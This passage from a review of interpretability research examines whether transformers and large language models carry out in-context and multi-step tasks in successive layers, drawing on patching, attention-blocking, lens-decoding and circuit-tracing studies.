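The one-layer model with feedforward blocks did better and matched the best fixed plan Raj and Reddy could find. It has no earlier summary to use, so its advantage must come from the decoder. An attention-only model has to estimate θ as a linear function of the readings, whereas a nonlinear decoder can use the fact that each entry on the path has one of two known values.

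The deep model did clearly better still. According to the theory, no fixed plan can reach a loss this low at the same budget, so the deep model must have been adapting its measurements to the prompt. The benchmark may not be the best fixed plan, which weakens this argument. A full search over 255 coordinates would have taken too much computation, so the researchers considered only combinations of the level sums and the 15 nodes in the top four levels. But training the one-layer model was also a search for a good fixed plan, without that restriction, and it produced nothing better than the benchmark.

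The two models have equal budgets, but the deep model has more weights than the one-layer model because it has a feedforward block in every layer. Under the theory, extra weights could not improve a one-layer model that is already at the limit for fixed measurements, but comparing models with the same number of weights would test this directly.

The deep model also fell short of the adaptive plan, even though that plan is only a heuristic. Doubling the number of examples and adding layers to the feedforward blocks made no meaningful difference. Training may have trouble finding the full sequence of choices, because it does little to specialise a later layer in one branch until the earlier layers reliably encode which branch the task is on.

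### Swapping the keys

A low loss shows that the network adapts, but not that it moves down the tree. To test whether it does, Raj and Reddy patched the keys of a deep model with eight layers. They ran it on a prompt from one leaf, the donor, and saved the key matrix from each layer. They then ran it on a prompt from a different leaf, the target, and replaced the key matrices from some layer onwards with the donor's. The examples still came from the target task, but the later layers now measured the directions suited to the donor.

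A network with a fixed plan would build the same key matrices for every prompt, so the swap would change nothing. If the network instead follows a path through the tree, the damage from the swap should depend on where the two tasks' paths split. If they split at the first branch, both tasks still require measuring the root in layer 1, but from layer 2 onwards the donor's keys point to nodes where the target's entries are all zero. If they split only at the eighth branch, the donor's keys point to the right node in every layer.

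For an ideal network that measures exactly the nodes on the path, the equation for θ gives the share of its squared length that the swap would hide:

| Branch at which the paths split | Layers with the donor's keys | Layers that measure a wrong node | Share of θ missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 50% |
| First | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 6% |
| Fifth | 1 to 8 | 6 to 8 | 3% |
| Eighth | 1 to 8 | None | 0% |

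The trained model showed this pattern. The loss was large when the donor's path split off early and the swap began in an early layer. Raj and Reddy saw no such effect when the donor was close to the target or the swap began late. Swapping in new examples from the target's own leaf also did no harm, which rules out the swapping procedure itself as the cause of the loss.

This is the best evidence in the paper for inference from coarse to fine, because it connects the order of the layers to the order of the levels. Inspecting the key matrices directly to see which coordinates each layer measures would strengthen it further. The trained model has a higher loss than the ideal plan, so it may follow the path only roughly, or combine single nodes with sums over several nodes.

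### Conventional attention

Raj and Reddy designed their architecture around the theory, so they repeated the experiments with more standard transformers. These updated the whole residual stream and computed keys and values from it in the usual way. Each head's keys and values were still single numbers, which kept the three models at *M* heads each.

With linear attention, the three models again tied on the Gaussian prior. On the tree prior, the losses were higher than before, perhaps partly because the models trained for 4,000 steps instead of 40,000. The deep model and the one-layer model with feedforward blocks still separated at about 2.8 measurements, the limit the theory predicts for fixed plans.

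Softmax attention gave similar results on the tree prior, but the budget is harder to interpret. A linear head computes one average over the examples and shares it with every position, whereas a softmax head can weight the examples differently for each position. The same number of softmax heads can therefore move more information, and the one-layer model can work in ways the theory doesn't cover.

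The researchers also repeated the key swap with conventional linear attention, using the same inputs for the donor and the target. Distant donors again did more harm than close ones, and late swaps did none. This result is harder to interpret, because the swap transfers the keys themselves and not just a rule for producing them, as it does in the constrained model. The keys may contain the donor's outputs *y*. If so, the swap mixes evidence about the donor's task into the average, which alone would do more harm when the two tasks differ more, even in a network that never adapts. The loss curves are better evidence that conventional models adapt.

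### How far the theory reaches

The experiments show that training can produce adaptive inference when the data make it useful, but not how often real data do. Raj and Reddy chose a prior in which each branch has its own next question, and noise and a small budget keep the network from handling all the questions at once. In natural tasks such as translation, each branch plausibly has its own next question too.

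It is much less clear whether language models are limited by how much information their heads can communicate. Their heads typically use vectors of 64 or 128 numbers, and each layer has many heads. If one layer can collect everything that distinguishes the likely tasks, the theory gives no reason to expect the work to spread over several layers. Pooling also ignores the order of the examples, which is appropriate for regression but not for documents. It also leaves out heads that retrieve a specific earlier token, such as induction heads.

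Raj and Reddy did not test a language model. The closest independent evidence comes from studies with other aims, and it supports at most parts of the coarse-to-fine account.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, also argue that transformers narrow down hypotheses layer by layer. They gave a six-layer transformer pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, with a new matching in every sequence. After *k* − 1 pairs, the best prediction for a new input spreads probability evenly over the unused outputs, so its uncertainty is log₂(21 − *k*) bits. The trained network's uncertainty differed from this by only 0.003 bits on average. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and attention in later layers concentrated on the possibilities the examples had left open.

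The network evidently needed all its layers, but this doesn't show that it adapted its measurements. The task requires only a list of the outputs already used. One round of attention could gather that list, because no output on it changes which information the network needs next. A trained network may also depend on every layer only because each layer learned to work with the previous layer's output.

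In Raj and Reddy's model, attention covers all the examples equally in every layer, while the information it extracts changes. This is different from a narrowing of attention itself. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), the same three researchers measured how much attention narrows from the first layer of a language model to the last. Attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread, fell by about 86% in models with standard attention but only about 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses a compressed form. When they removed a direction that tracks uncertainty from single layers of a small language model, the model's apparent Bayesian behaviour did not suffer in proportion. Neither result is evidence for or against adaptive measurement.

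Language models do go from general to specific in their guesses at the next token. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers favour frequent tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. But a model could refine its guesses this way after identifying the task in one step.

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) supports the more general claim that the structure of the data determines whether depth helps. It compares one-layer and two-layer transformers on the same random grammars. In one regime, both improved together at first, then the one-layer network stalled while the two-layer network reached the lowest possible loss. With sparse grammars, the second layer made no difference. This result, too, concerns grammars stored in the weights, not tasks identified from examples.

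Tabular foundation models may be the best chance for an independent test. These transformers take a table as their prompt, with labelled rows as the examples and an unlabelled row as the query. TabPFN-3, the main subject of *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), turns each row into a vector and then applies 24 transformer layers to the rows. As in the regression task, the order of the examples carries no information.

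Evidence so far suggests that tabular models have more layers than they need. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, examined six tabular models and found substantial redundancy between layers in several. They interpret this as repeated refinement, with neighbouring layers doing overlapping work. They also built a model that runs a single layer repeatedly, which performed comparably to the original with 20% of the weights.

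Redundant layers are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the theory, in which each layer makes a unique measurement. The looped model fits more easily. The instruction "measure the node that the last sign points to" is the same at every level of the tree, so one layer that takes the summary as input could in principle carry it out repeatedly. Researchers could distinguish adaptive measurement from plain refinement by giving a tabular model tables drawn from a Gaussian prior and from a tree prior, then patching the intermediate summary of one table into the run on another. Under adaptive measurement, the patch should change which features of the rows the next layers extract.

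## Do large language models handle in-context tasks in successive stages?

Raj and Reddy built their data to reward working in stages. Language models learn from ordinary text, so researchers have to look inside them after training to find out whether they divide a task between layers. The clearest result is that models identify the task from the examples well before they finish carrying it out. There is also evidence that they do the parts of a composite task in order, but they seem to use other routes at the same time.

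### Where the examples stop mattering

In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave four models with 3 to 7 billion weights example translations between English and French, followed by a new sentence to translate. They blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards and repeated this for every layer. If a model can still translate, the vectors at the new sentence must already encode the task by that layer.

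When the blocking began in an early layer, the models hardly translated. In the middle layers, starting it one layer later could raise the translation score by more than 20 points out of 100. After that, attention to the examples made little difference. LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, reached this point around layer 14 when translating into English and layer 18 when translating into French. GPT-Neo, also with 32 layers, reached it only around layer 25.

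Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the sentence to be translated, to check whether the models had simply finished processing the whole prompt by then. The models depended on that sentence until much later, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never fully recovered their normal performance. So the models were still processing the query after they had stopped relying on the examples.

Translation is a familiar task, so this experiment shows where a model recognises a task rather than where it learns a new one. The result fits the work on function vectors, which researchers extract from early-middle layers. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) describes a similar turning point in the geometry of the activations. Information about the task first becomes more compact, as the layers extract it from the examples, and later expands.

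### A circuit for labelling sentences

When the labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" for pleasant evenings and "bar" for bad meals, recognising the task is not enough.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that models handle in-context tasks in three successive operations. The model encodes each sentence, merges that encoding with the label that follows it, and then copies the labels of sentences that resemble the query. Disabling these operations seriously damaged performance, but the paper also lists bypass mechanisms that solve the task in parallel.

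*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces a circuit of this kind in much more detail in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The table shows the circuit's main parts in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0.

| Layers | Attention heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 16 | Detect that a label has occurred before |
| 10–23 | About 20 | Record at each label the class of the sentence before it |
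| 22–23 | 2 | Write the class of the query at the last position |
| Mainly 21–29 | About 90 | Match the query's class against the recorded classes and collect the labels |
| 30–35 | Several dozen | Turn the collected labels into output probabilities |

The heads that collect the labels work like induction heads, except that they match on the class of a sentence instead of the identity of a token.

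To test the order, Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept the original label. They then took the activations at the labels from the changed prompt and patched them into the original run. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, patching layers 7–13 or layers 14–20 reproduced about two thirds of the change in the model's preference between the labels. Patching the first seven layers or the last seven had very little effect, because the early layers had not yet recorded the class and the model had already read it by the last layers.

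Later layers also depend on the results of earlier ones. In Qwen3-4B, patching the two heads that write the query's class reproduced 40% of the effect of changing the query. Holding the query vectors in layers 24–35 at their original values removed 93% of that effect.

The models never learned some rules, such as those that depend on the third letter of a word. On these tasks, Gao and Gao manually wrote the correct class into the vectors at the labels, and accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later stages could therefore work at least partly once the missing result was supplied.

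Later layers also depend on early heads that detect repeated labels. The model chose the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, and 96% of the time with six. By default, the label-collecting heads put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt. A signal that some label has repeated makes them attend less to that token and more to the labels. Removing the 16 early detectors roughly halved the difference in this signal between prompts with and without repeated labels.

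But each job in the circuit involves many heads spread over several layers, and the layer ranges for different jobs overlap. Removing any single label-collecting head reduced the log-probability margin between the right label and the wrong one by at most 0.09 nats, while removing 20 together reduced it by 0.74. Only about 60% of the effect of switching a class passes through these heads. In SmolLM3-3B, adding the class signal in four layers helped more than adding the same total amount in one. Gao and Gao take this to mean that each layer reads and reshapes what the previous one wrote.

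These are the stages of a single classification. They don't tell us whether a model would find an antonym before capitalising it.

### Two rules from one set of examples

Yang and colleagues claim that, in composite tasks, a model learns the rules for the two subtasks at different depths and applies them in order. These are separate claims, because a model could learn both rules at the same depth and then apply them one after the other.

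The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 15 composite tasks. Each prompt contained five examples with inputs and final outputs but no intermediate steps. Some tasks combined knowledge with a change of spelling, as in "fast → Slow". Others combined knowledge with translation, such as naming a river's country in French. In the rest, the model had to pick an item from a list and then transform it. For example, "spicy, cowardly, hoop" gives "h", the first letter of "hoop".

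To test the first claim, they used the blocking method of Sia and colleagues on 500 prompts per task. As the blocking began in later and later layers, the models typically moved from an answer that followed one rule, such as "slow", to the complete answer, "Slow". The accuracy curves for the two answers cross in an X shape.

The X shape is good evidence that the two rules become available at different depths. It is weaker evidence about which becomes available first, because Yang and colleagues count either single-rule answer as intermediate, so "Fast" would qualify. The results on the spelling tasks also have a simpler explanation. The word "slow" is normally written in lower case, so a model that had applied only the antonym rule would write it that way by default, and the late rule might affect only the form of the output.

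A test on realistic instructions also suggests that format comes late. Yang and colleagues took 69 prompts that combined a request with several constraints, and blocked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attention to the constraints only. Another language model scored how well it followed each constraint. Scores for output format rose sharply when the blocking began between layers 17 and 20, while those for tone and required content rose more gradually. Different instructions evidently take effect at different depths, but tone and format requirements are not successive steps of a calculation.

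### Does each rule have its own vector?

The second test of the first claim is the patching experiment, in which Yang and colleagues inserted the average vector from 100 composite prompts into prompts without examples. They tested each subtask separately. For "fast", the correct answer is "slow" in the antonym test and "Fast" in the capitalisation test. They define the strength of a subtask vector as

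strength = (accuracy with the vector − accuracy without it) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without them)

If accuracy on antonyms is 10% without examples, 90% with them and 58% with the inserted vector, the vector adds 48 points and the examples add 80, so the strength is 48/80 = 0.6. A strength of 1 means that the vector raises accuracy as much as the examples do.

The average in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66 for six representative tasks. Over all 15 tasks it was 0.60, compared with 0.48 in Mistral-7B. These averages don't show the large differences between the two rules.

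| Composite task, Llama-3.1-8B | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Country of a landmark, then French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Last of three countries, then its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last of three landmarks, then its country | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The high scores for the second rule in the list tasks are weak evidence that the vector conveys only that rule. The query in the capital-city test contains only one country, so choosing the last item makes no difference, and a vector that conveyed the whole composite task would also score close to 1.

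The nine tasks without a list are more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first rule scored between 0.88 and 1.01 on each. A vector for the whole task would make the model name a landmark's country in French, which is wrong when the test requires English. So some layer must hold a vector that conveys the first rule without the second.

On the same nine tasks, the second rule scored at most 0.49. The vectors may convey it poorly, or the model may add the second rule to a vector that already contains the first, so that no layer holds the second rule alone. The separation is less reliable in Mistral-7B, where the first rule scored anywhere from 0.06 to 0.96. Yang and colleagues report the result from the best-performing layer, so these scores don't show the order in which the vectors appear.

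### From "slow" to "Slow"

To test the claim that models apply the rules in order, Yang and colleagues left the examples visible and used the logit lens to decode every layer into words. At each layer, they scored the intermediate and final answers by averaging one divided by the answer's rank, so an answer that always ranked first would score 1 and one that always ranked second would score 0.5. Intermediate answers scored highest in the middle layers, and final answers overtook them a few layers later.

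This evidence comes from ordinary runs of the model, which makes it the most direct view of "slow" turning into "Slow". However, the researchers did not replace the decoded "slow" with another word to see whether the later layers used it. The spelling tasks are a problem here too, because if a middle layer only represents the city of Paris, the lens will probably show "Paris" before "paris", even if the model never treats the usual spelling as a separate step. Tasks such as naming the capital of the last country in a list are a better test, because the intermediate answer is a different thing from the final one.

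Yang and colleagues note that they chose clearly different kinds of subtasks, which probably made the stages easier to separate. They also leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that the logit lens works less well in earlier layers. A common alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output. It tends to show the answer in earlier layers, which can hide the intermediate steps researchers are looking for.

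The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which instead estimates how a small change in a layer's vector would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying a vector by Jₗ converts it to the final layer's coordinates, and the model's output matrix then turns it into words. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copied an unrelated sentence. At one token of that sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model could have copied both numbers to that token from earlier positions, so this isn't conclusive evidence that it did the subtraction there. Even this lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

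### A test on a 671-billion-weight model

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for intermediate values in DeepSeek V3. The model has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. One task gives it a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79, so the successive values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. These values differ from one question to the next, so the model has to find them from the prompt.

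Over 500 questions, the logit lens at the answer position showed the operands in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. But the model got only 31% of the questions right when it had to answer immediately.

Adding a string of dots before the answer raised accuracy to as much as 61%. The intermediate values now appeared across the dots, in the same layer order as before. Dots don't carry results back to the first layer as written steps do, but they give the model more positions where it can compute in parallel.

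Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what it stores at the dots. They took pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but different values of the middle variable, and copied the key and value vectors at the dots from one question to the other. The rank of the other question's answer improved from 236 to 15, and the model's answer changed 35% of the time. The model gave the other question's answer only 6% of the time, so the swapped vectors influenced the result but didn't fully determine it.

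Errors on another task suggest that finding values and combining them are separate operations. The model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with dots before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was not.

### Questions that chain two facts

A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" also requires two steps. The facts come from the model's weights, so answering it doesn't require learning a task from examples. But the intermediate result is clearly Texas, which makes it easier to test whether the model uses it.

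*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that require two facts to answer. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the intermediate entity appears in early layers and the second step takes place in later ones. Patching a vector from a late layer into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that the intermediate entity sometimes appears too late, when too few layers remain to look up the second fact.

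Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the model's feedforward blocks with a trained substitute made of 30 million features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed the connections between active features. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

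They then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate result changed the final answer to match, and this kind of evidence is missing for "slow" and "Slow".

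The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they present, including this one, are successes.

Shortcuts are a general problem for tests of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can give that answer without working out the year or the host. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

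Another way to rule out shortcuts is to train models on invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing anything down, the models could not combine two invented facts they had learned separately, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. No shortcut could connect an invented fact to the answer, so when the models succeeded, they must have done both steps internally.

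The number of stages does not always match the number of facts a question requires. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a study that found four stages in different layers for a question that required only one.

### When the answer appears before the intermediate facts

Most of this work concerns two-step questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions with up to four steps. They used only questions that GPT-J or Llama 3 8B had answered correctly and whose individual facts the model could also produce. They decoded the vectors by inserting them into a second prompt.

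If the model works through the chain in order, the intermediate entities should become readable in earlier layers than the answer. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each became readable in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers looked for the intermediate entities at the end of the subject's name and for the answer at the end of the question.

| Steps in the question | First intermediate entity | Second | Third | Answer |
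|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | – | – | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | – | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

With two steps, the answer appears last, as expected, but with four it appears before the first two intermediate entities. A layer can only use what earlier layers have computed, so a model that can produce the answer at layer 4 can't have derived it from entities that first appear at layer 5 or 6.

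Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't generally resolve multi-step questions one step at a time. In their account, the early layers recall many related facts in parallel at different positions, including some for later steps, and attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them. The answer that appears early acts as a rough guess, which has more influence in weaker models and on longer questions.

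This is the most direct evidence against a strict order, but it has limits. GPT-J didn't show the reversal on four-step questions, where the answer first appeared at layer 9.5 on average, after all three intermediate entities. GPT-J answered only 42 of these questions correctly, compared with 275 for Llama. Decoding is also least reliable in the first few layers, though Llama's reversal on four-step questions remained after the researchers filtered out suspicious outputs.

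Being able to read the answer from an early layer also doesn't show how the model produces its final answer. The model might first pick a common country or language based on the wording of the question, then reach the same answer through the intermediate facts. It would then be using both a shortcut and a chain of steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the Dallas example.

A model could also combine later links before earlier ones without guessing. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers prompts that list the links of a chain, such as "a b", "b c" and "c d", followed by a question about what "a" leads to. The first layer joins the two tokens in each pair. In every later layer, positions that share a token can combine what they contain, so "b c" and "c d" can merge before "a b" is added. Under these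 rules, a network with *L* layers can follow between 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) steps, which is four to nine steps for three layers.

These rules are idealised and apply to facts in the prompt, and the experiments with three-layer networks showed that such parallel reasoning requires wide vectors. They still show that a model can use its layers to solve a chain properly without resolving the first step first.

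### Models that can do without some of their layers

Lad and colleagues found, in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), that language models tolerate having layers deleted or neighbouring layers swapped. This suggests that layers don't each carry out an indispensable step, because removing one should then ruin every step after it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás and colleagues conclude that later layers refine the answer instead of composing new steps.

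Sia and colleagues found a similar difference between the middle and the end of the network when they removed attention from one layer at a time. LLaMA-7B translated worse without attention around layers 15 to 18, close to where it stopped needing the examples. Removing attention from a layer near the end usually made little difference. The damage to GPT-Neo was much greater and occurred around layers 10 to 15. Even models with the same number of layers can therefore differ in where a stage occurs and how easily it is disrupted.

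This redundancy rules out a strict sequence of one essential step per layer, but it is consistent with broader stages. The circuit for labelling sentences still works after losing any one head because many others do the same job. A stage that spans several layers could likewise tolerate the loss of one layer, and swapping two neighbouring layers within it might do little harm. A more demanding test would remove all the heads that do one job, or move a whole group of layers ahead of the group whose output it depends on.

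The finding that later layers mainly refine answers fits some of the evidence for ordered steps better than the rest. When "Slow" overtakes "slow" late in the network, the model may only be adjusting the form of a word it has already chosen. The Dallas experiment is harder to explain this way. Changing the state from Texas to California made the model name a different city, so the later computation must have looked up a new fact.
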